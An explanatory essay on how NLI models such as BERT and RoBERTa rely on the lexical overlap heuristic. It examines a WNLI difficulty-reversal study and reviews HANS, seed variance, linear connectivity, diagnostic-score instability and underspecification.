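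Adila and Kang describe hard supporting pairs in WNLI but do not say that the contradicting pairs were easy, which a complete reversal would require. The training pattern was also not clear-cut. By epoch 8, supporting and contradicting training examples were visibly mixed in the easy region, so many contradicting examples were no longer hard. Adila and Kang saw much less mixing among the WNLI pairs in the ambiguous region. They conjecture that the model had by then learned something more general than the heuristic but was slower to apply it to OOD examples.

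They also calculated the correlation between overlap and confidence after each epoch, for all examples together and for each label separately. Over all examples, the correlation was fairly low in every dataset, and on WNLI it drifted downwards. Among entailed WNLI pairs (those whose premise implies the hypothesis), it kept rising during training and moved well away from the values for MNLI. Confidence on these pairs is the probability the model gives to "entailment", so the model gave that label more probability when the overlap was higher.

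Adila and Kang also conjecture from the correlations that models are more prone to use the heuristic on OOD data, and that what a model has learned about the different labels is consistent on familiar data but conflicts on OOD data.

Greater use of the heuristic does not easily explain the flip in difficulty. The supporting pairs, which are entailed and have high overlap, would be especially easy for a model that relied more on the rule "high overlap means entailment", but they stayed hard on WNLI. Something besides the heuristic must have made the model less likely to predict "entailment" on WNLI.

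### How WNLI differs from MNLI

WNLI comes from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test in which a system has to work out what a pronoun refers to. For *GLUE*, a collection of nine language tasks, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) converted the challenge into sentence pairs by replacing the pronoun with each possible referent. For example, the premise "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence" implies the hypothesis "The city councilmen feared violence" but not the hypothesis "The demonstrators feared violence".

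The premise contains every word of both hypotheses, so the overlap is 1 for each. This is typical because each hypothesis is a piece of the premise with the pronoun replaced by a possible referent, as Kocijan, Creţu and colleagues point out in *A Surprisingly Robust Trick for the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2019). Both referents usually appear in the premise, so the entailed hypothesis and the other one have about the same overlap.

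Wang and colleagues report that WNLI's training split is balanced between the two labels. The heuristic is therefore right on only about half of the pairs, compared with 89% in MNLI, so the correlation between overlap and the label almost disappears but does not reverse.

Two of WNLI's better-known oddities do not affect the experiment. The test set is 65% "not entailment", but Adila and Kang did not use it. The development set repeats some hypotheses from the training set with the opposite label, so a model that memorises the training examples gets those development examples wrong. Their models had not trained on WNLI, so this could not happen. Adila and Kang also describe WNLI as sentences taken from fiction books. According to Wang and colleagues, this is true of the test set, but *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) notes that the training split overlaps heavily with the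 original Winograd collection. People wrote that collection's sentences by hand to defeat simple statistical methods, so the training split differs from MNLI mainly in how it was constructed, and less in genre.

A more serious problem is that nearly every WNLI pair has the heuristic's feature, so almost every entailed pair supports the heuristic and almost every other pair contradicts it. Saying that the supporting pairs are hard is therefore nearly the same as saying that the model rarely answers "entailment" on WNLI. A program that always answered "not entailment" would get all the supporting pairs wrong and all the contradicting pairs right.

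A model might well have such a one-sided tendency on WNLI, because it has few other cues to use. Choosing between the two hypotheses takes common sense about councils and demonstrators, and an NLI model receives only one hypothesis at a time, so it cannot compare them. People score 95.9%, but when Kocijan and colleagues wrote, no earlier system had beaten 65.1%, the score from always giving the more common answer on the test set. Their own BERT model reached 74.7% after they trained it on similar pronoun problems and converted the task from sentence pairs back into a choice between referents. The format affects scores on other versions of the Winograd task too. *Precise Task Formalization Matters in Winograd Schema Evaluations* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2020) reports that presenting the problems as multiple choice raised performance by 2 to 6 percentage points.

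The overall accuracy of a model trained on MNLI does not show whether it predicts entailment too often or too rarely. *WANLI* (2022) reports 56.1% for RoBERTa-large on the combined training and development pairs of WNLI. With balanced labels, the accuracies on entailed and non-entailed pairs average about 56%. The heuristic could produce 92% on entailed pairs and 20% on non-entailed pairs, while the flip that Adila and Kang conjecture could produce the reverse.

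### How difficulty can reverse when reliance does not

A small calculation shows how both of their main observations could arise from a model that responds to overlap in the same way everywhere. The numbers are invented for illustration and do not come from Adila and Kang. Suppose that on the training data, the probability of "entailment" depends on overlap $o$ as

$$P(\text{entailment}) = \sigma(-3 + 6o), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

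The function $\sigma$ turns $z$ into a probability that rises with $z$. At full overlap, $z=3$ and the probability is 0.95. If other features of WNLI pairs, unrelated to overlap, subtract 5 from $z$, then at full overlap $z=-2$ and the probability is 0.12.

Suppose instead that the response to overlap did reverse on WNLI, so that $z = 4-6o$. The probability at full overlap is again 0.12, but it now rises as overlap falls.

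| Overlap | Training | WNLI, same response, lower level | WNLI, reversed response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.31 |

The table gives the probability of "entailment", which is the model's confidence on supporting examples. Its confidence on contradicting examples is 1 minus that value. With the lower level, confidence at full overlap falls from 0.95 to 0.12 on supporting examples and rises from 0.05 to 0.88 on contradicting ones, which is a complete difficulty reversal. But the coefficient on overlap is 6 in both cases, and raising overlap from 0.8 to 1 still increases the probability of "entailment", by 0.09 in training and 0.08 on WNLI.

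The subtraction does not need to be exactly 5. Anything above 3 makes supporting pairs harder than contradicting pairs at full overlap.

The lower level and the reversed response give the same probability at full overlap, so a map containing only full-overlap pairs could not distinguish them. Among entailed WNLI pairs with varying overlap, confidence should rise with overlap from 0.04 to 0.12 under the lower level, but fall from 0.31 to 0.12 under a reversed response. Adila and Kang found a positive correlation between overlap and confidence, which is evidence against a reliance reversal, although it is weak, for reasons given below.

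The same calculation explains the apparent conflict between the labels. On non-entailed pairs, confidence is the probability of "not entailment", so it falls from 0.96 to 0.88 as overlap rises from 0.8 to 1. If half the pairs at each level of overlap are entailed, average confidence is 0.5 at both levels, and the correlation over all pairs is zero. One rule, applied in the same way to both labels, would therefore produce a correlation that is strong among entailed pairs but weak overall. A small imbalance between the labels could make the overall correlation slightly negative.

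A stronger correlation on WNLI also doesn't have to mean that the model relies more on overlap there. By the end of training, the model had fitted nearly all the MNLI examples, and their probabilities were close to 1. If other evidence adds 4 to $z$ on entailed MNLI pairs, raising overlap from 0.8 to 1 moves the probability only from 0.997 to 0.999, which other differences between examples can easily obscure. On WNLI, the same increase in overlap with the same coefficient changes the probability by 0.08, forty times as much.

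Measures of heuristic use that compare the two groups have the same weakness. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022) defines a heuristic score as performance on supporting examples minus performance on contradicting ones. In the illustration, this difference in average probability at full overlap would go from +0.91 in training to −0.76 on WNLI. A researcher could read the change of sign as a reversal in heuristic use, even though only the general level of "entailment" answers has changed.

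Adila and Kang did not look for features of WNLI that might lower the level, but its ambiguous pronouns are a plausible candidate. The premise about the councilmen uses only a pronoun to say who feared violence. A model that cannot resolve the pronoun may treat both hypotheses as unsupported and answer "neutral" to each. It would then be wrong on the supporting pair and right on the contradicting one because of a fairly sensible caution unrelated to overlap.

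### Three labels and two

MNLI has three labels (entailment, neutral and contradiction), while WNLI has only entailment and not entailment. A model trained on MNLI produces three probabilities, so testing it on WNLI requires deciding which of them count as the probability of "not entailment". Adila and Kang do not state which they counted.

How "not entailment" is matched to the model's three labels can decide whether contradicting examples look easy. Suppose the model gives a non-entailed WNLI pair probabilities of 0.10 for entailment, 0.75 for neutral and 0.15 for contradiction. If "not entailment" covers both neutral and contradiction, confidence is 0.90 and the pair is easy. If it covers only contradiction, confidence is 0.15 and the pair is hard. Supporting examples are unaffected, since "entailment" means the same thing in both datasets.

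The datasets also number their labels differently. In Hugging Face's widely used copy of *GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation benchmark)*, 0 means "entailment" in MNLI and RTE but "not entailment" in WNLI, while 1 means "entailment" in WNLI and "neutral" in MNLI. Anyone who compared the numbers without converting them would score each non-entailed WNLI pair by the probability of "entailment". Contradicting pairs would then appear easy for a model that followed the overlap heuristic, and supporting pairs would appear hard.

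Nothing in the paper suggests that Adila and Kang made this mistake, and the rising correlation among entailed pairs is some evidence against it. With unconverted numbers, confidence on those pairs would be the probability of "neutral", which should fall as overlap rises. But the error would produce the pattern that surprised them, so the conversion is worth checking before looking for a deeper explanation.

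### How much the results can support

Only one of the three comparisons, the model trained on MNLI and tested on WNLI, properly tests for the flip. The other two use RTE, and Adila and Kang note in their captions that RTE contains few examples related to the heuristic. When RTE is the test set, it has few supporting and contradicting pairs whose difficulty could flip, and when it is the training set, it has few from which to tell what was hard in training.

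The researchers initialised all their runs with the same random seed, so this comparison rests on a single model. That is a particular problem for the overlap heuristic, because accuracy on examples that contradict it ranged from 5% to 55% across otherwise similar BERT models in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019). The results appear as plots, with no table of the correlations or of each group's average confidence. To keep the maps readable, they plotted only a sample of the examples.

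The correlation among entailed pairs also depends on small differences in overlap. The hypothesis nearly copies part of the premise, so overlap drops below 1 mostly for incidental reasons, such as a possessive name replacing "his". One new word lowers overlap to 0.75 in a four-word hypothesis but only to 0.9 in a ten-word one, so overlap within WNLI partly measures the length of the hypothesis. If the model favours "entailment" for longer hypotheses, its confidence would rise with overlap even if overlap had no effect on it. Adila and Kang do not say how they handled capital letters and punctuation, which could also change overlap by as much as these small differences.

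They acknowledge a version of this problem as one of their two limitations: some unobserved variable might explain the correlation between overlap and confidence. They propose repeating the measurement on random subsets of the data, which would show whether the correlation is stable but would not remove a confounding variable. If longer hypotheses have higher overlap in the whole dataset, they will tend to have it in every random subset too.

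The other limitation they state is the choice of datasets. They write that researchers should select OOD data more carefully, so that it is as distinct as possible from the training distribution. This might give more reliable confidence scores, but it would probably make the flip harder to interpret, because if the test pairs differed from MNLI in more ways, more features besides overlap could have lowered the probability of "entailment".

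The study suggests that future work look for the cause of the contradiction between hard training examples and hard OOD examples, and test whether methods that correct for a mismatch between distributions change the result. It also proposes adding other heuristics, such as negation, and running similar experiments on images and other kinds of data.

### The same heuristic on other test sets

No published replication of the WNLI comparison seems to exist. The closest experiment is by Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*. They trained RoBERTa-base and BERT-base on MNLI for three epochs with three random seeds each, and measured overlap by the same formula. They merged "neutral" and "contradiction" into a single "non-entailment" label. Then they tested the models on all of SNLI, divided by overlap and label. The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy:

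| Overlap | Entailed pairs | Non-entailed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 99.7% | 17.6% |
| 0.8 to just under 1 | 95.9% | 92.7% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 91.5% | 84.5% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 85.8% | 90.2% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 78.5% | 93.8% |
| Above 0 to 0.2 | 68.6% | 96.0% |
| None | 77.2% | 93.6% |

At full overlap, examples that support the heuristic are easy and those that contradict it are hard, as the heuristic predicts. The difficulty does not reverse here, even though the model was trained on a different dataset from SNLI. Accuracy on entailed pairs is also much higher at full overlap than at low overlap, so the model answers "entailment" more readily when the sentences share more words.

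Rajaee and colleagues describe the poor accuracy on entailed pairs with little overlap as a "reverse" bias. The model treats shared words as a sign of entailment, and so treats their absence as a sign of non-entailment. The term "reverse" could therefore cause confusion, because the direction of the model's reliance on overlap has not changed.

A smooth curve like the one in the illustration can only roughly describe the steep drop from 92.7% to 17.6% on non-entailed pairs as overlap goes from nearly full to full. Part of the drop may come from wrong labels. Rajaee and colleagues warn that SNLI contains noisy examples, especially in its rarer groups, and non-entailed pairs with full overlap are one of those groups. If the drop is real, small differences in overlap near 1 strongly affect the model's predictions, and the narrow range of overlap in WNLI would be less of a problem for the correlation.

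Crowd workers wrote sentences for SNLI in much the same way as for MNLI, so SNLI may be too similar to MNLI to reveal a reversal. HANS, which McCoy and colleagues generated from templates, is quite different. RoBERTa and BERT both scored 98.5% on entailed HANS pairs, but on the other pairs RoBERTa scored 48.2% and BERT scored 29.3%. Examples that contradict the heuristic were harder for both models, as they were in training.

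HANS and WNLI both consist of pairs with full or nearly full overlap. If supporting pairs are easy on HANS and hard on WNLI for models trained on the same data, the amount of overlap cannot explain the difference. The cause must be another feature of the sentences, how the labels were converted, or variation between training runs.

Another experiment by Rajaee and colleagues shows how much a model's tendency to answer "entailment" can shift. They gave BERT the NLI task as a fill-in-the-blank question, before any NLI training and again after training on small samples. Before NLI training, it scored 57.5% on entailed HANS pairs and 53.1% on non-entailed ones. After training in the 512-example setting, it scored 100% and 0.1%. Overall accuracy fell only from 55.3% to 50.0%, because the gain on entailed pairs offset most of the loss on non-entailed ones. Every HANS pair has full overlap, so these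 scores cannot show whether the model had become more sensitive to overlap or had just begun to answer "entailment" to everything. The shift on WNLI was in the opposite direction, but it is hard to interpret for the same reason.

### An experiment that would decide

To find out whether reliance reversed, researchers would have to change the overlap of WNLI pairs without changing their meaning. They could do this by adding the words "and true is true" to the hypotheses, as Naik and colleagues did with MNLI (described by McCoy and colleagues). This lowers the overlap without changing the correct label. Potts (2020), in *Adversarial testing*, gives the example "The country's history has been turbulent and true is true". Adding the phrase to "The demonstrators feared violence" lowers the overlap from 1 to 4/7, or 0.57, if each distinct word counts once.

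The phrase is odd, and the model might respond to the oddness rather than the overlap. A control could add the phrase to the premise too. The hypothesis would be identical in both versions, but its overlap would be 0.57 in one and 1 in the other. Researchers could make the same edits to held-out MNLI pairs and compare the effects on the two datasets. They should compare changes in $z$ (the log-odds of "entailment") as well as in probability, because a probability already close to 0 cannot fall much further.

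They would also need to train several models with different seeds, give all three output probabilities, and report how often each model answers "entailment" on WNLI. The possible explanations predict different combinations of results:

| Explanation | "Entailment" answers on WNLI | Effect of lower overlap on the probability of "entailment" |
|---|---|---|
| Lower level, same response | Rare | Falls on both MNLI and WNLI |
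| Reliance reversal | Rare | Falls on MNLI, rises on WNLI |
| No response to overlap on WNLI | Rare | Falls on MNLI, no change on WNLI |
| Unconverted label numbers | Common | Falls on both MNLI and WNLI |

If the pattern appeared with only some seeds, the flip would come from particular training runs rather than from the shift from MNLI to WNLI. The rate of "entailment" answers is the easiest of these measurements because it requires no new training or edited sentences, only counting the existing model's answers to about 635 pairs.

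## How much reliance on heuristics can a good in-distribution score hide?

A model trained on MNLI could follow the lexical overlap heuristic wherever it applies, or ignore it completely, with almost no effect on its in-distribution accuracy. McCoy and colleagues counted 261 pairs that contradict the heuristic among the 392,702 in the training set, or 0.07%. If held-out data have the same mix, a model that gets every such pair wrong scores 0.07 percentage points lower than it would if it got them all right. That is six or seven of the 9,815 pairs in the MNLI development set. On a set of this size, the score of a model with a true accuracy of 84% could easily differ from that figure by 0.4 points by chance.

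SNLI is much the same. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that the premise contains every word of the hypothesis in 8.8% of entailed pairs and in only 0.2% of the others.

How much a score can hide depends on how common the contradicting examples are. Let $A$ be overall accuracy, $c$ the share of test examples that contradict the heuristic, and $a_{\text{con}}$ the accuracy on them. Errors on contradicting examples can't exceed the total number of errors, so $c\,(1-a_{\text{con}}) \le 1-A$, which gives

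$$a_{\text{con}} \ge 1-\frac{1-A}{c}.$$

For a model with 84% accuracy, the right-hand side is above zero only if contradicting examples make up more than 16% of the test set. If they are rarer than that, the model could be getting all of them wrong.

Some heuristics apply widely enough for the overall score to limit how low accuracy can be where they fail. Crowd workers who wrote hypotheses for MNLI often used words such as "never" and "nothing" to create contradictions, so the hypothesis alone gives clues to the label. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on hypotheses alone, and it labelled 53.9% of the MNLI test set correctly, compared with 35.4% for always giving the most common label. They called the pairs it got right "easy" and the rest "hard". DIIN, the best of three full NLI models they tested, scored 77.0% overall, 87.6% on easy pairs and 64.1% on hard ones. Because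 46% of the pairs are hard, the formula guarantees only about 50% accuracy on them. Even for this widespread heuristic, an overall score of 77% can hide a gap of more than 20 points. Some of that gap is probably unrelated to the heuristic, because hard pairs may also be more difficult for a model that reads both sentences properly.

### A test set made of rare cases

Ordinary held-out data contain too few pairs where word overlap gives the wrong answer to measure how much a model relies on it, so McCoy and colleagues generated 15,000 such pairs for HANS, along with 15,000 where it gives the right answer. They generated 1,000 examples from each of 30 templates, which are sentence patterns with slots for nouns and verbs. Each of the three heuristics HANS tests has ten templates, five where the heuristic is right and five where it is wrong.

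The first is the lexical overlap heuristic. The second, the subsequence heuristic, is the rule that a premise implies any unbroken string of its words. It fails on "The doctor near the actor danced", which does not imply "The actor danced". The third, the constituent heuristic, is the same rule limited to complete grammatical units, such as clauses. It fails on "If the artist slept, the actor ran", which does not imply "The artist slept".

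McCoy and colleagues chose words that would make every combination plausible. Otherwise a model could reject "The book read the student" because books don't read, without comparing it with the premise. They also used only verbs that appeared in the relevant constructions at least 50 times in the MNLI training set.

They tested four models trained on MNLI. DA ignores word order, ESIM reads the words in sequence, SPINN uses a parse tree, and BERT was then the state of the art. All four were nearly perfect on most templates where the heuristics are right. Where the heuristics are wrong, their accuracy, averaged over the five templates for each heuristic, was:

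| Model | MNLI test set | Overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72.4% | 1% | 3% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77.3% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67.0% | 2% | 6% | 10% |
| BERT | 84.1% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

Guessing would give 50%. BERT's averages also hide large differences between templates. It scored 39% on pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor" but 0% on subject-object swaps, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

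The templates produce some awkward sentences, so McCoy and colleagues tested people on them too. Three linguists averaged 97%. Crowd workers averaged 76%, even after the researchers excluded 105 of 200 for failing simple control questions. Crowd workers in an earlier study scored 92% on MNLI, so HANS is harder than MNLI for people too. But the crowd workers were about equally accurate on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%), while the models got nearly all the entailed pairs right and nearly all the non-entailed pairs wrong.

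McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new examples from the HANS templates to the MNLI training set and retrained all four models. BERT then did very well on HANS, but its MNLI accuracy rose only from 84.1% to 84.4%, too little to reveal the improvement. BERT had not necessarily learned how the sentences work, though. When some templates were left out of the added examples, it scored 3% on pairs such as "Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors" and "The banker ran", which it had labelled correctly before the extra training. It had probably overgeneralised from examples where "unless" or "if" cancels the implication.

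### One hundred BERT models

Each of those results describes a particular trained model. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* tested how much such results depend on chance by fine-tuning BERT (training the pretrained model further) on MNLI 100 times. Every run started from the same pretrained BERT and used the same data for three epochs. The runs differed only in the initial values of the small classifier on top of BERT and in the order of the training examples.

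Accuracy on the MNLI development set ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%. The models also agreed about individual pairs. Any two of them gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs on average, and all 100 were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs and wrong on 526. On the HANS pairs that contradict the overlap heuristic, they differed enormously:

| Type of contradicting pair | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
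| Subject-object swap | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Prepositional phrase ("the judge behind the manager") | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause ("the banker who the tourists saw") | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| Conjunction ("the presidents and the tourists") | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive ("were helped by") | 0% | 4% | 1% |

On pairs that support the heuristic, every model scored between 93% and 98%.

The 2019 finding that BERT scores 0% on subject-object swaps therefore depended partly on luck. Another run could have scored 66.2%, and the difference would not have shown in its MNLI accuracy. The failure on passives, however, appeared in every run, so it evidently comes from something the runs shared, such as the pretrained model or the MNLI data.

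Two models that agree on 93.1% of the MNLI development set disagree on about 680 pairs, but only six or seven pairs in the whole set would be expected to contradict the overlap heuristic. Comparing the models' answers pair by pair would therefore reveal little more about their use of word overlap than comparing their total scores.

### Do heuristic and generalising models form separate groups?

A model's loss is high when it gives true labels low probability. If each possible setting of the weights (the model's internal numbers) is a location and the loss is its height, training moves downhill until it reaches a low point. *BERTs of a feather* suggests that this landscape has many low points that are about equally good on MNLI. Small differences at the start of training could then lead to quite different models.

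Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, examined this landscape using the same 100 models. For two models with weights $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, they measured the MNLI loss of the mixtures

$$\theta_\alpha = \alpha\,\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_B, \qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1.$$

If the loss stays low all the way along this straight line, the two models lie in the same basin. Juneja and colleagues first compared the five models that did best on contradicting overlap pairs with the five that did worst. Models within each group were well connected, but the lines between groups tended to cross a ridge of higher loss. They then sorted all 100 models into two clusters using only the loss on MNLI:

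| Cluster | Models | Mean MNLI accuracy | Mean accuracy on contradicting overlap pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 88 | 84.4% | 30.1% |
| Smaller | 12 | 83.9% | 9.6% |

Juneja and colleagues call models with higher scores on the diagnostic set "generalizing", but the larger cluster still got most contradicting pairs wrong. Models in that cluster tended to follow the constituent heuristic, which requires some knowledge of grammar, while those in the smaller cluster treated sentences more like unordered collections of words. The runs may therefore have differed mainly in which heuristic they adopted.

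The clusters also differed by half a point in MNLI accuracy, more than twice the standard deviation within either cluster. Across these 100 runs, models with higher MNLI accuracy tended to do better on contradicting overlap pairs, so in-distribution accuracy gave some information about their reliance on heuristics. The contradicting pairs can't explain the half-point difference, because an accuracy gap of 20 points on 0.07% of the data changes the total by about 0.01 points. The models in the smaller cluster must also have been slightly worse at something more common in MNLI, perhaps because they made less use of grammar.

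The ridge separates the heuristic and generalising models only along the straight line between them. Juneja and colleagues found curved paths between the two groups along which the MNLI loss stays nearly constant. Models along these curves often did worse than the generalising model at one end on overlap pairs that contradict the heuristic. Many models that have good MNLI loss but generalise poorly therefore exist near the ones that training finds.

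Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, tested where in the network heuristic and generalising models differ. They took the ten best (generalising) and ten worst (heuristic) of the 100 models on contradicting overlap pairs, joined the early layers of one model to the later layers of another, and measured the combined model's accuracy on MNLI. Joining them at an early layer barely reduced accuracy. Joining them in the last quarter of the network reduced it significantly if one model was heuristic and the other generalising, but hardly at all if both came from the same group. The models seem to have built similar representations of the sentences but used them differently in the final layers.

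Both experiments used only MNLI data to find a difference between models that barely shows up in MNLI accuracy. However, Brown and colleagues already knew from HANS which group each model belonged to, and did not test whether their method could sort unlabelled models. Juneja and colleagues sorted models without HANS, but still needed it to interpret the clusters.

### How unstable are diagnostic scores?

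Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) showed in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets* that the problem extends well beyond BERT and HANS. They trained eight kinds of NLI model with ten random seeds each, then tested them on standard datasets and on diagnostic sets, each designed to test a particular ability.

A small test set gives less stable scores than a large one even if the models are equally good, so they adjusted for size. If $s$ is the standard deviation of accuracy across seeds and $n$ the number of examples, their normalised deviation is

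$$\frac{s_{\text{diagnostic}}}{s_{\text{MNLI}}}\sqrt{\frac{n_{\text{diagnostic}}}{n_{\text{MNLI}}}}.$$

For BERT-base, the standard deviation was 0.24 points on MNLI and 1.51 on HANS, a ratio of about 6.3. HANS is about three times as large as the MNLI development set, so its scores should be steadier. Normalising for size raises this ratio to about 11. The highest value in the study was 27.38, for RoBERTa-large on a test of numerical reasoning.

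A model can have a low normalised deviation because it fails consistently. This probably explains why ESIM's deviation was only 0.82 on HANS, lower than on MNLI, since ESIM had scored close to zero on every type of contradicting pair in the experiment by McCoy and colleagues.

Scores also fluctuated within a single training run. On the numerical test, two neighbouring checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training) could differ dramatically while MNLI accuracy followed a smooth curve. Across the checkpoints of each run, MNLI and SNLI scores had rank correlations above 0.95, but their correlations with scores on the diagnostic sets were low. Researchers usually keep the checkpoint that scores best on standard held-out data, which gives little assurance that it will do well on the diagnostic sets.

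Zhou and colleagues chose checkpoints by their scores on 80% of a diagnostic set and tested them on the other 20%. For BERT-base, mean accuracy rose from 61.6% to 64.3% on HANS and from 41.1% to 48.2% on the numerical test. The standard deviation across seeds hardly changed on HANS, from 1.57 to 1.51 points, but tripled on a test that adds irrelevant words to reduce word overlap. Selecting checkpoints this way therefore raised mean accuracy but didn't make results consistent across seeds.

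### Single examples and groups that move together

To find out where the instability comes from, Zhou and colleagues split the variance of accuracy into two parts. Let $C_i$ be 1 if a model gets example $i$ right and 0 if it gets it wrong. Accuracy on $N$ examples is the average of these values, and across training runs its variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{Acc}) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i}\operatorname{Var}(C_i)}_{\text{single examples}} + \underbrace{\frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i<j}\operatorname{Cov}(C_i,C_j)}_{\text{pairs of examples}}.$$

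The first part comes from individual predictions that change from run to run. The second part is large when the same runs tend to get the same examples right.

Suppose a test has 100 examples and a model gets each one right in half of all training runs. The variance of each $C_i$ is then 0.25, and the first part is $100\times0.25/100^2=0.0025$ regardless of how the examples are related. If they are independent, the covariance is zero and the standard deviation of accuracy is $\sqrt{0.0025}$, or 5 points. If they instead form ten groups of ten, and a model gets each group either all right or all wrong, there are 450 pairs within groups, each with a covariance of 0.25. The second part is then $2\times450\times0.25/100^2=0.0225$.

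| How the 100 examples behave | Single-example part | Covariance part | Standard deviation of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 0.0025 | 0 | 5 points |
| Ten groups of ten | 0.0025 | 0.0225 | 16 points |
| All move together | 0.0025 | 0.2475 | 50 points |

Mean accuracy is 50% in every row, and each individual example is equally unstable.

Zhou and colleagues found this pattern in real data. The table gives the square root of each part for BERT-base, in percentage points:

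| Test set | Total | Single examples | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| HANS | 1.51 | 0.10 | 1.51 |
| Numerical reasoning | 3.76 | 0.33 | 3.74 |

Single examples account for more than half of the variance on MNLI but less than 1% on HANS, where nearly all the variance comes from examples that models tend to get right or wrong together.

### Do the templates exaggerate the instability?

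The 1,000 subject-object swaps in HANS share one structure and a small vocabulary, so a model that changes its answer to one is likely to change its answers to many others. Zhou and colleagues found blocks of highly correlated predictions that matched the templates, and concluded that the lack of variety was a major cause of the unstable scores. The size adjustment makes the instability look worse because it treats 1,000 near-duplicates like 1,000 unrelated sentences. A normalised deviation of 27 therefore doesn't mean that the model's general ability varies 27 times as much as its MNLI accuracy.

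Their other results support this objection. They tested two groups of numerical problems from the same collection, one from natural sources and one synthetic. For BERT-base, the normalised deviation was 1.03 on the natural problems and 13.17 on the synthetic ones.

But we would also expect correlated answers if models follow different rules. If one run uses word order to identify the subject and another ignores it, the two will disagree about every pair where word order matters. The range from 0% to 66.2% on subject-object swaps is best understood as a large difference in one ability, measured many times. It is weak evidence of how often the models would differ on a varied sample of English sentences.

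Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, showed how to separate real differences between training runs from luck with a particular test set. The covariance part of the variance in accuracy, with a small correction for the number of examples, estimates how much the runs would differ on unlimited data from the same source. In 60,000 runs on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.15 points, but the estimated real variation was only 0.033 points. Runs that did best on half of the test set did almost no better than average on the other half.

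Jordan also trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The real variation in their accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.034 points on the standard test images and 0.257 on a test set of sketches, more than seven times as much. He did not find out why it was larger on the sketches. The sketches don't come from sentence templates, so models can differ more on shifted data even when the test examples aren't near-duplicates.

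His method, applied to the BERT-base figures from Zhou and colleagues, gives a real standard deviation of about 0.16 points on MNLI and 1.51 on HANS, which is roughly nine times as large. Both estimates are rough because they come from only ten seeds. The HANS estimate also covers only new sentences made from the same 30 templates, so it doesn't show how much the models would vary on other kinds of sentences.

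### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) proposes a general explanation for results like these. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. If those models behave differently on other data, arbitrary choices such as the random seed determine which behaviour the user gets.

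They distinguish this from structural failure, in which the most accurate model on the training distribution has to use a misleading feature. In Colored MNIST, for example, a model that ignores colour loses about 10 points of in-distribution accuracy. On MNLI, a model that handles subject-object swaps correctly loses no accuracy and may gain a few hundredths of a point, so choosing a model by MNLI accuracy barely affects whether it uses word overlap.

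Variation between seeds is evidence of underspecification, but a lack of variation doesn't prove a structural conflict. All 100 BERT models failed on passives, although a model that handled passives correctly would have scored no worse on MNLI. Training can consistently favour one of several equally accurate solutions, for example because the feature behind a heuristic is easier to extract.

D'Amour and colleagues repeated the NLI experiment with BERT-large and also varied the pretraining, which *BERTs of a feather* had kept fixed. They pretrained the model with five seeds and fine-tuned each version 20 times. MNLI accuracy again stayed within one point, from 83.4% to 84.4%. Its rank correlation with HANS accuracy across the 100 models was 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.27. Its correlations with other diagnostic tests ranged from about zero to 0.43, and were highest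 on sentences with spelling errors. Scores on many tests differed systematically between the five pretrained versions, so some of the variation came from pretraining.

The researchers found similar variation in how strongly models associate occupations with gender. They fine-tuned BERT to rate how similar sentences are, and measured how closely its ratings for men and women in various jobs followed the actual share of women in those jobs. Test accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.21 with this measure. In a second task, working out what a pronoun refers to, the correlation was 0.08. So a model could be accurate without relying strongly on these associations.

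D'Amour and colleagues found a weak correlation between MNLI accuracy and HANS score, while Juneja and colleagues found that MNLI accuracy partly predicted success on contradicting overlap pairs. These results may differ because D'Amour and colleagues used a larger model and the total HANS score, which combines groups of examples on which accuracy can move in opposite directions. Among the models that Juneja and colleagues studied, those with higher MNLI accuracy did better on contradicting overlap pairs but worse on pairs that contradict the constituent heuristic.

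Noise also weakens any correlation across seeds. By the estimate above, only about 44% of the variance in BERT-base's MNLI scores reflects real differences between models. If the same were true of BERT-large, measuring MNLI accuracy perfectly would raise its correlation with HANS from 0.07 to about 0.1, still very weak. The more important limitation is that these models' in-distribution accuracies span just one percentage point. The results therefore show that the score is a poor guide for choosing between nearly tied models. Comparisons across different architectures span a much wider range of accuracy and can show strong correlations.

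### What later models changed

These experiments used models from 2020 and earlier, and their failure rates are out of date. RoBERTa has BERT's architecture but was pretrained for longer, and Juneja and colleagues found that it did significantly better on contradicting overlap pairs. Its runs also did not divide clearly into two clusters. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* compared five sizes of BERT on HANS and found that larger models relied much less on the heuristics, and that reliance gradually fell during fine-tuning. Today's large language models differ from BERT in scale and training, so BERT's HANS scores are weak evidence of how much these newer models rely on heuristics.

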